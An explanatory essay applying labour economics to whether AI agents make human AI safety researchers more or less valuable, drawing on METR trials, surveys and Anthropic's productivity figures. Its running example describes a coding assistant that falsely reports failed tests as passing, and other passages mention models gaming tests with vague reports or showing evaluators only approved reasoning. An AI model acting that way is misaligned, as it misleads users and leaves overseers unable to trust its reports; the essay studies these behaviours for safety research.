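# AI research automation as a multiplier of, or substitute for, human safety researchers

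## What does AI safety research consist of, and who does it?

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, and on detecting when they do not. Alignment research is the part that concerns a system's goals and conduct. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives lay readers the usual definition of the alignment problem, which is getting a system to do what its user wants. An aligned system is not necessarily competent, since it can try to do what the user wants and fail. It is not necessarily good either, since a system that helps a scammer run a phishing campaign is aligned with the scammer.

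Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety lists dozens of lines of work. Some researchers adjust a model's behaviour by training it further. Others study which of a network's internal computations produce which outputs, or look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Researchers working on "control" assume that a model may be acting against its overseers and try to work out how people could still get useful work out of it. AI models now do some of this research, and it is unclear whether that makes human researchers more or less valuable.

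### One project from start to finish

Suppose a company's coding assistant sometimes tells users that a program passed its tests when it failed them, and a small team of researchers wants to reduce this kind of deception.

A team studying deceptive reports by AI models first has to decide that the problem deserves several months of work, ahead of others such as flattery or the habit of exploiting loopholes in training. No dataset can settle this, so the team has to guess which faults will matter in later, stronger systems and whether a few people can make progress on this one. Then they have to define the problem precisely. A false report may be an honest mistake, which needs a different remedy, so the team counts a report as deceptive only if the model's own log of the session records the failure and its message to the user denies it.

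The team then designs the experiment. Suppose the idea is to train the model on examples of assistants that report failures openly. The team needs a comparison model that gets the same amount of extra training on unrelated material, since any change might otherwise come from the extra training itself. It also needs tasks outside programming, to test whether the model reports failures openly there too. The team should also write down in advance what result would count against the idea. Everything from choosing the problem to designing the experiment is research judgment, which people in the field often call research taste.

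Coding and running the experiment are execution, because they carry out a plan that is already settled. The researchers write the test tasks, the training script and a program that scores the reports. They start the jobs on a computing cluster, restart the ones that crash and collect the numbers. Little of this work is specific to safety. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* notes that many alignment tasks involve typical software and machine-learning engineering, such as writing and debugging complicated code, using computing power and finding good training data. An agent built for ordinary programmers is therefore immediately useful to a safety team.

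Analysis is part execution and part judgment. Plotting the results is easy, but someone has to decide what they mean. If deceptive reports fall from 20% to 4%, the obvious reading is that the model became more honest, but it may instead have learned to write vague reports that never quite deny anything, which the scoring program counts as honest.

Verification means checking that a result is correct and that it shows what the team says it shows. To do this, someone reads transcripts, tries a second scoring method and repeats the training from scratch. Safety research poses a difficulty that most engineering doesn't, because the model being studied can react to the test. Transformer points out that models able to detect a test could learn to display only the reasoning their evaluators would approve of. If they did, the team would learn very little from a clean result.

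Writing up the research is mostly execution, except for deciding how strong a claim to make. Getting the result used takes judgment and some standing in the organisation, because somebody has to persuade the people who train the company's next model that the method is worth the extra computing time and a possible loss of performance.

Models had made the most progress in the middle of these nine stages, with coding, running experiments and the easier half of analysis. Transformer reported in 2026 that models could write the code, run the experiment and plot the results if given a description and some human supervision.

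### Research that experiments can test, and research that they cannot

The deception project produces a number that can turn out badly for the team, but some alignment research has no such measure. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a 2025 essay by Joe Carlsmith, sorts research by how people tell good work from bad. Carlsmith works at Anthropic on the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. The easiest work to evaluate is what he calls "number-go-up", where people only have to check whether a clear metric improved. Much of the work on making AI more capable is like that. In normal science, which is harder to evaluate, reviewers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new, testable predictions. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate because people can't rely mainly on experiments or formal proofs and have to fall back on "just thinking about it".

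Empirical alignment research, such as the deception project, is normal science in this scheme. Conceptual alignment research addresses questions such as what would count as good evidence that a system far more capable than its examiners is safe. Nobody can settle such questions by experiment today, so one researcher proposes an argument and others look for flaws in it. Carlsmith's model cases of conceptual work are philosophy and futurism, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement than in science. He is therefore more hopeful about automating empirical research. He also expects this to help with conceptual research, since automated empirical researchers could test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI systems and their output.

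The distinction between empirical and conceptual research differs from the older one between empirical and theoretical research. *AI safety technical research career review* places most of the field on a spectrum from experiments with current systems to theoretical work, which includes both conceptual and mathematical research. For automation, conceptual and mathematical research belong in different categories. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because the methods for checking a proof are strong and well established.

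On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects that ordinary science relies on conceptual work far more than this sorting suggests. The commenter had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters and found published figures that differed widely. A researcher who trusted only measurements would probably conclude that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. According to the commenter, the figures actually differed because one of the measurements rested on an unstated false assumption, which could be discovered only by thinking about the method.

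The objection is a good one, and it also applies to the deception project. The team's definition assumes that the model took into account any failure recorded in the log. If the model often overlooks that part of the log, the experiment measures inattention rather than deception, however many times it is run. So even an empirical project has a conceptual part, usually near the beginning, and faster execution doesn't fix errors made there.

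### Agents

An agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster to carry out a task over many steps, whereas a chatbot returns an answer. Given the team's experimental plan, an agent can open the files, write the training script, run it, read the error message, change the script and run it again, for hours if needed.

Agents are usually measured by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, often one half. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests new models. One of its staff wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* in early 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least on some attempts, 14 of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight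 hours. It solved four of them reliably. By then, agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very exact specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that need judgment than on coding. When asked to design new tests of AI models, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A time horizon does not measure how much faster a researcher works with an agent.

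### How many people do this work

Safety researchers work at AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits. *AI safety technical research*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes several roles. Strong software engineers can apply for contributor roles in empirical research even without a background in machine learning. People who could get into a leading machine learning PhD programme are on track to become research leads, who in most teams do more to choose and design the research. Theoretical alignment research suits people who are very strong in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

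*Transformer* estimates that roughly 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risks in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about 600 by 2025. A September 2025 tally put the number of full-time equivalents working on technical safety at about 620, across 68 active organisations. Its compiler based this total on guesses for each organisation, made after looking through staff pages, LinkedIn and published output.

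The guesses are rough. One university centre is listed with 10 people, but a researcher there thought 18 was closer, and one organisation is listed twice. A larger problem is that the method counts only people whose employer calls itself a safety organisation or has a known safety team, so it misses most Chinese groups and academics who do the same work under another name. For one line of work alone, adjusting models after their initial training, Arb Research estimates that company teams come to more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense". Six hundred is therefore best read as a lower bound, and a looser definition of safety work could double it. The field is small either way. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

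Many people also want to join the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of what organisations and training programmes have published about hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. That is more than three times the 2025 count of technical staff, although some of the fellows may work on policy. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

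AI safety organisations are short of experienced people. They have few senior researchers who could supervise beginners, so they look for recruits who need very little supervision, which few beginners do. Research managers are particularly hard to find. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that hundreds may apply for a post, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to have several offers.

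More money has not ended the shortage of people who can do this work. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the funds to grow to many times its size but was held back by the supply of people, according to an August article by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*. METR had 35 staff and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. New laws may add to the demand. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature would require outside evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months, and *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a regime.

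Most of those who describe a shortage are employers and career advisers, who have reason to want more applicants, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that in many cases the only available sources are outdated or unreliable. Still, an employer that offers half a million dollars and cannot fill its posts does face a shortage. Judging by what these employers ask for, they lack people who can choose, direct and check research much more than people who can write code.

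### Multiplier and substitute

Automation is a multiplier for human safety researchers if it makes one more of them more valuable, and a substitute if it makes one more of them less valuable. Value here means the useful safety research that the extra person adds while money, computing power and the rest of the staff stay the same. Let *F*(*H*, *A*) be the amount of useful research that *H* human researchers produce when the level of automation is *A*. One more human then adds

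*F*(*H* + 1, *A*) − *F*(*H*, *A*).

If this difference grows as *A* rises, automation is a multiplier. If it shrinks, automation is a substitute.

The value of hiring another researcher can fall even as the output of existing researchers rises. A nonprofit might have two researchers who each complete four experiments a year, so a third would add four more. AI agents then let each researcher complete twelve, which triples the pair's output to 24. If there are plenty of experiments worth doing, a third researcher now adds twelve, and automation has tripled the value of hiring one. But if the two have good ideas for only 24 experiments a year, they can do them all themselves, and a third researcher who brings no ideas adds nothing.

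Carlsmith uses "hand-off" to mean the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the safety and soundness of automated alignment research. He distinguishes this from the point at which AI does every intellectual task in the field as well as the best human experts. An AI system that capable might still need human supervision to be reliable, in which case an additional supervisor would be useful.

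The answer can also differ between candidates. If the third person at the nonprofit is an engineer whose strength is writing experiment code, automation is a substitute, because agents already supply most of what the engineer would bring. If the third person is good at finding problems nobody else has noticed, automation is a multiplier. The limit of 24 rises, and each new idea is worth more than it used to be because agents can carry it out within days.

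## When does automation raise the demand for researchers, and when does it lower it?

The value of a third researcher at the two-person nonprofit depended on whether the pair would run out of ideas or working hours first. Economists have studied the same problem in textile mills, farms and offices. Their models separate several effects that people tend to conflate when they say AI makes researchers more productive.

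### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models production as a range of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Making a shirt, for instance, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. The model orders tasks by people's advantage over machines, from smallest to largest. Machines do the tasks up to a cut-off, people do the rest, and automation moves the cut-off. In a safety project, the cut-off has moved past coding and running experiments and is now somewhere in the middle of analysis.

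Moving the cut-off has two opposite effects on the demand for people. The displacement effect is that people lose the tasks machines take over. The productivity effect is that projects become cheaper, so somebody may pay for more of them, and each still needs people for the remaining tasks. Either effect can be larger. The productivity effect is proportional to the money saved, so it is strong where workers are scarce and expensive, and weak where a machine is only slightly better than a cheap worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save little "so-so technologies". Their example is automated customer service, which displaced staff without doing the job well.

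By this reasoning, safety research is a favourable case, since experienced researchers are scarce and expensive. But even there, an agent can be a so-so technology. If its experiments contain so many errors that the researcher spends the saved hours looking for them, the engineer who used to write the code has lost that work and the project is no cheaper.

New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. They estimate that in the United States from 1947 to 1987, displacement by automation lowered the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were 0.7% and 0.35%. The figures are rough because they inferred both effects from changes in labour's share of each industry's income that wages and capital costs could not explain, rather than by counting tasks. Still,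 the estimates suggest that new tasks don't always offset displacement. In safety research, the new tasks include reading agents' logs for shortcuts and deciding which automated results deserve a closer look.

### A 40-hour project

Suppose a project takes a researcher 20 hours of execution and 20 hours of judgment and checking, and agents make the execution eight times faster. Execution now takes 2.5 hours and the whole project takes 22.5. In the time that one project used to take, the researcher completes 40/22.5 = 1.78 projects. Faster agents would add little. Even if execution took no time, the project would still take 20 hours, so output could only double.

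This calculation assumes that projects will still need execution and judgment in the same proportions as before, but those proportions may change. In the study of deceptive reports, the team had to think hard about which comparison model to train, because each one took a lot of work. With agents, it could train eight and see which differences mattered, so extra execution would replace some of the thinking.

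Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, which the METR researcher Thomas Kwa has applied to AI research. Let *E* be the amount of execution and *J* the amount of judgment that a researcher supplies, each as a multiple of its level before agents. Research output is

*Y* = [½ *E*^ρ + ½ *J*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The halves are the shares of time that the two kinds of work took before agents. The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily execution can stand in for judgment. If agents make execution *g* times faster and the researcher divides the working week as well as possible, output rises by the factor

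*U* = [½ *g*^(σ − 1) + ½]^(1/(σ − 1)).

At σ = 0, which economists call fixed proportions, execution can't replace judgment, and with *g* = 8 the formula gives the same 1.78 as the simple calculation. As σ approaches 1, the production function approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, *Y* = √*E* × √*J*. The researcher then still spends half the week on execution, gets eight times as much of it done in those hours, and produces √8 = 2.83 times as much research. At σ = 0.5, the figure is 2.18. These differences grow as execution gets faster. As execution time approaches zero, output approaches twice its original level at σ = 0 and four times at σ = 0.5, while under Cobb-Douglas it grows without limit.

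There seems to be no estimate of σ for safety research. Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5 at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. (This eightfold rise is in the amount of code, while the eight in the 40-hour project refers to speed.) Under fixed proportions, people who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code, because the other half of their work would limit their output. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise would require agents to make coding about 114 times faster and people to spend 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible.

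Some of the extra code is probably padding, or things nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa lists several such things from his own office, including a web page that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. He also notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling. Still, fixed proportions could fit the count only if it overstated useful code at least fourfold. It is less certain that the result carries over to safety research, because more code may not help much when a project depends on deciding what a measurement means.

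### When one bad step ruins the rest

The arithmetic so far has counted projects without considering their quality, but one bad step can ruin a project. If the scoring program in the deception study accepts vague reports as honest, the careful training done before scoring is worthless.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any one task can destroy most of the product's value, as the failure of O-ring seals destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each task has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's value that survives the task, and these shares are multiplied together.

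Suppose each of the nine stages of the deception project has a quality of 0.9. The finished study keeps 0.9^9, or 39%, of its potential value. If agents raise the quality of coding, running experiments and analysis to 0.99, it keeps 52%. Better verification also becomes more valuable. Raising its quality from 0.9 to 0.95 would have added 2.2 percentage points without the agents' improvements but adds 2.9 with them, a third more, because more of the study's value now depends on verification.

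In this model, Kremer assumes that quantity can't make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. The same may hold for people who check experiments. He also considers work done in successive stages, where the best workers belong at the end because a mistake there wastes the most earlier work. In Rembrandt's workshop, for example, assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. That is an argument for putting the best researchers on verification, but this version of the model assumes that people notice a defective piece and stop working on it. In a study of deception, a team may not notice that it defined the term poorly until the study is finished, if ever, so the early stages need good people too.

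Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to Kremer's model. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more hours for the others and does them better. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on the economist Alex Imas's Substack, calls this the "focus effect" and works through the algebra. To apply it to the 40-hour project, suppose the quality of each half is proportional to the hours the researcher spends on it. If agents do all the execution as well as the researcher did, the researcher can spend 40 hours on judgment instead of 20, and the project is worth twice as much. The project gains value as long as the agents' execution is more than half as good as the researcher's was.

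Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, and that indices of how "exposed" a job is to AI will overstate displacement because they add up tasks as if they were independent. The mechanism is plausible for research, where people often complain that they have no time to think. But the size of the gain depends on the assumption about hours, which is generous because a researcher's second 20 hours of thinking about the same experiment are rarely as useful as the first 20.

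### How much more research would anyone pay for?

Even if each researcher becomes much more productive, a funder may want fewer of them. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition for an industry in which labour is the only cost. If output per person rises by a factor *U*, the cost of each project falls by the same factor. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. The number of projects they pay for then rises by *U*^*e*. Since each researcher completes *U* times as many, the number of researchers changes by the factor

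*U*^*e* / *U* = *U*^(*e* − 1).

With *U* = 1.78, a team of 10 shrinks to 5.6 if *e* = 0, because the funder wants the same ten projects and needs fewer people for them. It stays at 10 if *e* = 1 and grows to 17.8 if *e* = 2. A higher *U*, as under Cobb-Douglas, makes both changes larger, so the team would shrink to 3.5 at *e* = 0 and grow to 28 at *e* = 2.

The elasticity *e* also determines whether automation acts as a multiplier (*e* above 1) or a substitute (*e* below 1). If the team stays at ten and each further project is worth less than the one before, at the rate *e* implies, agents raise the value of one more researcher by 33% when *e* = 2 and lower it by 44% when *e* = 0.5.

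Employment in American cotton mills first rose with automation and then fell. Output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills hired more workers. By the second half of the twentieth century, people had most of the cloth they wanted. Jobs in weaving broad cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports. Bessen argues that when a product is expensive, people forgo many of its uses, and each price cut makes some of those uses worthwhile until few are left.

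Safety research is funded mostly by foundation grants and AI company budgets, not by customers who buy more when the price falls, so *e* depends on how these funders decide what to spend. A foundation that has set aside a fixed sum will spend it whatever a project costs, so *e* is exactly 1 and the same ten people complete 1.78 times as many projects. If the foundation moves money from other causes because safety grants now achieve more, *e* is above 1. A company team that must run a set list of tests before each release has an *e* near 0, since nobody needs the list run twice. Laws such as the one proposed in Massachusetts would lengthen the list, which would raise demand at any price. Employers hiring because of such a law could easily mistake this increase for a high *e*.

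The agents that make safety research cheaper also make it cheaper to improve a company's models. An executive dividing money between the two therefore won't necessarily find that safety research has become the better investment.

The closest measurements are of commercial research and development (R&D). Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2000), in *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?*, used tax changes in nine rich countries to estimate that a 10% fall in the cost of R&D increases R&D by 1% in the short run and by just under 10% in the long run. That puts *e* at about 0.1 in the short run and a little under 1 in the long run, so the team of ten would become 6 people at first and almost 10 eventually. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020) compared firms on either side of a size limit for tax relief and could rule out an *e* below 1.1, so the team would grow to at least 10.6 people. They think the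 response was so large because the firms were small.

These are weak guides to safety research. The firms could hope to sell their inventions, and a 10% fall in cost is much smaller than the 44% fall in the example. The figure could also be higher for safety research because the field is so small that nobody is working on many of its questions, much as demand for cloth went unmet before the power loom. But an unanswered question raises *e* only if somebody pays to have it answered. For grant-funded research, a figure near 1 seems a reasonable guess over several years, with a lower one for the first year or two, while budgets and plans stay the same.

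When a grant is fixed, spending on agents or computing power leaves less money for salaries. If agents take a fifth of a grant that would otherwise pay for ten researchers, the rest pays for eight.

### Leads and implementers

A team that stays at ten may not keep the same ten people. Suppose five are research leads, who do all the judgment and checking, and five are implementers, who do all the execution. Everyone earns the same and works 40 hours a week. Each project takes 20 hours from a lead and 20 from an implementer, so the team completes ten projects a week. Once agents make execution eight times faster, a project still needs 20 hours from a lead but only 2.5 from an implementer, or eight leads for every implementer. Under fixed proportions, the funder would want the following team.

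| | Projects a week | Leads | Implementers | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| With agents, *e* = 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| With agents, *e* = 1 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 10 |
| With agents, *e* = 2 | 31.6 | 15.8 | 2 | 17.8 |

The same tool is a substitute for implementers and a multiplier for leads. Even at *e* = 2, when the team as a whole nearly doubles, demand for implementers falls by more than half. All five would keep their jobs only if *e* exceeded 3.6. Demand for leads doesn't fall even when *e* is 0.

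The result is much milder if execution can substitute for judgment. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), half the salaries still go to implementers, so at *e* = 1 the team keeps five leads and five implementers and runs far more experiments per project. In general, the number of leads changes by the factor *U*^(*e* − σ), so the number rises when *e* is larger than σ. This is because a funder can respond to cheaper execution by paying for more research, which needs more leads, or by using more execution and less thought in each project, which needs fewer. If σ were 1 and *e* were 0, the five leads would fall to 1.8.

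The table also assumes that the funder can find the extra leads. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, considers two extreme cases, one in which workers move freely to the tasks that remain and one in which they can't move at all. If the implementers can become leads, the team reaches 17.8 projects a week. If they can't, the team still completes only ten, because the five leads still have only 200 hours a week. Most of the implementers then have nothing to do, since the execution takes 25 hours instead of 200. Safety organisations already lack people who can direct research, so the second case is probably closer to the truth at first. The extra demand would then raise the pay of existing leads.

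American data from 1980 to 2018 show a similar split between jobs. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two occupations that lost much of their routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving that takes training. Their real hourly wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' routine work had been the expert part of their job, and they were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing. Their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

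Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. When automation removes the easy part of a job, fewer people are qualified for what is left, and they earn more. When it removes the hard part, more people enter the occupation and pay falls. Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, who once needed to know the streets. Once satellite navigation made that unnecessary, there were many more drivers, and they earned less.

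A research lead is like the accounting clerk, because coding was the part of the job that many other people could do. An engineer hired to write experiment code is closer to the inventory clerk or the taxi driver. If the remaining work is starting agents and restarting them when they crash, many more people can do it. But if it is reading transcripts for signs that a model has gamed the test, few people can, and an engineer who learns to do it is in the same position as a research lead. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because computers did the bookkeeping faster than demand for it grew. They rule this out in their model by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1, but that may not hold in safety research.

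Imas's post is more hopeful about junior staff. It mentions a debate among academics over whether AI makes research assistants more or less valuable, and argues that both professors and assistants can now concentrate on ideas. That is true of assistants who have their own ideas and an employer willing to let them try some, but less so of those hired to clean data.

### If agents do every stage

All of these gains for human researchers depend on people still doing some stage of the work. A reader of Imas's post summarized what the model implies for such workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". The post gives a reason to expect a sudden change. An employer that automates one task out of twenty still pays a person for the other nineteen, but automating the last task saves the whole salary, so that task attracts the most investment.

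Automation might first remove the human checks in the middle of a project. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps in which a person must check AI's output. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one, so a long chain takes no more checking than a short one. An employer may therefore give AI a step that people do better, to avoid breaking the chain. Longer chains are more likely to fail, however. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of three succeeds 86% of the time. As AI improves, the employer may end up with a single worker, perhaps a less skilled one, who verifies the output.

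Suppose this happens to the 40-hour project and the only human work left is a five-hour check at the end. Output per person is then eight times what it was before agents. At *e* = 1 the funder still employs ten people, all as checkers, and at *e* = 0 it employs 1.25. But the assumption that a long chain takes no more time to check is doubtful for safety research. In the deception study, for example, a person who saw only the final graph would miss the vague reports.

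If agents could also do the final check reliably, human hours per project would fall to zero and the headcount formula would no longer apply, because labour would no longer limit the amount of research. Another researcher could contribute only by doing work that agents had not taken over. Such work would come mainly from Acemoglu and Restrepo's new tasks, but agents that can do every existing stage could probably learn many of these too. People might keep the tasks that others want a person to answer for, such as deciding whether the evidence is good enough to release a model.

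## How much more do researchers get done with AI agents?

Agents that made execution eight times faster would raise a researcher's output by a factor of 1.78 under fixed proportions and 2.83 under Cobb-Douglas. The real uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same researcher in the same month with and without agents. Employers and outside evaluators have estimated it with randomised trials, surveys, counts of code and logs of agents' work. Their figures range from a 20% slowdown in early 2025 to a twelvefold gain in late 2026.

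### A trial that became hard to repeat

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower.

The slowdown result is out of date, since the developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and many had little practice with AI tools. Their misjudgement still matters for interpreting later self-reports. As far as METR knows, no other study has both timed people's work and asked the same people how much time AI saved them.

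METR ran another trial in late 2025, but Kwa reports that developers came to prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could no longer measure the gain this way. Someone who expects an agent to save a day's work is unlikely to accept random assignment that might rule out using it. If the people who gain most stay out of a trial, or withhold the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will understate the gain.

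Developers who are willing to take part can still skew a trial's mix of tasks. Because they don't know whether AI will be allowed, they tend to bring tasks that are worth doing either way and leave out those that only an agent makes worthwhile. METR suspects that the mix of tasks in both of its trials fell somewhere between what people would do without AI and what they do with it. Trials also get more expensive as agents improve, because the experimenter has to pay for more hours of work done without AI.

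### Speed and value

METR therefore surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the work would have taken without AI, and about the value of the work to respondents, their teams or their managers. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

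AI agents can increase a researcher's speed by more than they increase the value of the output, so different estimates of the two can both be accurate. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours with AI, spending 30 on experiments that would have taken 60 hours by hand and 10 on an interactive data dashboard that would also have taken 60. The researcher has done 120 hours of work in 40, which is three times as fast. But without AI, nobody would have spent 60 hours on the dashboard. If it is worth about as much to the project as five hours of experiments done by hand, the week's output is worth 65 hours of those experiments, or about 1.6 times the value of 40 hours' work without AI.

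The value figure is the one that matters for hiring. An employer who mistook the speed figure for the uplift would conclude that one researcher could now do the work of three, but the researcher in the example does the work of fewer than two.

METR lists many weaknesses in the survey. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, and many of the other participants came from its staff's professional networks. METR designed two of the value questions to produce matching answers, but the answers didn't match. It also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could look at published work by two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

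Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The 2025 figure is from memory, and METR timed developers that same spring and found that they worked more slowly with AI. Those developers were different people doing different work, so the trial doesn't show that the respondents misremembered, but I would not rely on the 2025 figure.

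### Anthropic's surveys and its automation index

In August 2025, Huang and colleagues at Anthropic surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who reported an average productivity gain of about 50% and said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. In March 2026, the company polled 130 staff on its internal chat system, and their median estimate of their own productivity gain was fourfold.

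Better models probably explain much of that jump, but the wording of the questions may have inflated the fourfold figure. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff answer by estimating how long their present tasks would take without AI. Those tasks include dashboards and other things that only became worth making once AI made them quick to build, so the answers measure speed more than value. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited there was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR recommends asking managers about the value their teams produce, since managers already have to decide whether AI tools are worth the money.

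In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's research and development Claude carries out. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26% of the work and does none of it fully autonomously. Claude also produced most of the ratings, so any tendency it has to misjudge its own role would bias the index.

Even an accurate share would be hard to convert into a productivity gain. If Claude saved staff 26% of their working time and nothing else changed, the same work would take 74% as long and output would rise by 35%. But this leaves out the help people get from Claude on work they lead themselves, which would raise the gain, and the time they spend supervising the work Claude leads, which would reduce it.

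### From eight times the code to 2.5 times the research

Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports. Kwa used the eightfold rise in code per contributor at Anthropic to estimate how much more research each person gets done. He assumed that AI helps only with code and that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, which was roughly the median answer of the people he asked.

Under Cobb-Douglas, the uplift is again 2.83, and other elasticities give almost the same answer.

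| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Code per hour of coding | Share of time on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for thinking, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. They can then produce eight times as much code only if agents have made coding far faster, which leaves them a lot of time to think. If code replaces thinking easily, researchers spend most of the week coding, so a much smaller gain in speed produces the same eightfold rise. The uplift is about the same in both cases because the gain in speed is larger when extra code is less useful.

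The match is so close partly by luck. Let *M* be the factor by which code output rose. For values of σ near 1, and with half the time spent on code before AI, Kwa's approximation is

Δ ln *U* ≈ ¼ [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] (σ − 1).

The bracket is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4. At *M* = 8, it is 0.08, so raising the elasticity σ by one changes the uplift by about 2%. At *M* = 16, the same change in σ would raise the uplift by about 30%. If Anthropic's code output keeps growing, the uplift will again depend noticeably on σ.

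A bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code from 2026 is worth as much as one from 2024. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed some tasks where they could use AI and others where they couldn't, and they wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough middle value, which would cut the eightfold rise to 4.4. AI also probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Adjusting for that alone lowers the uplift to 2.33–2.66, and adjusting for wordier code as well lowers it to 1.84–2.08.

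Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than a factor of about two. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, and Kwa says the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones.

The estimate may need to be lowered further because some of the extra code is barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have redone a project's entire statistical method just for one sanity check. The production function accounts for some of this by assuming that extra code is worth less and less, but it doesn't account for people writing code because it has become fun. However, agents also help with reading, writing and analysis. If they made the other half of the job 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

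Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times. That seems reasonable for Anthropic in the spring of 2026, and is well below the fourfold gain its staff reported for themselves.

### Why research speeds up less than researchers

A researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done doesn't make the whole company's research 2.5 times faster, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to

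(labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

With the same compute, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 1.77, and an uplift of 2.5 speeds it up by a factor of 1.66. Doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's progress, weeks after its staff had reported fourfold gains.

By the autumn, the company was close to that doubling. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

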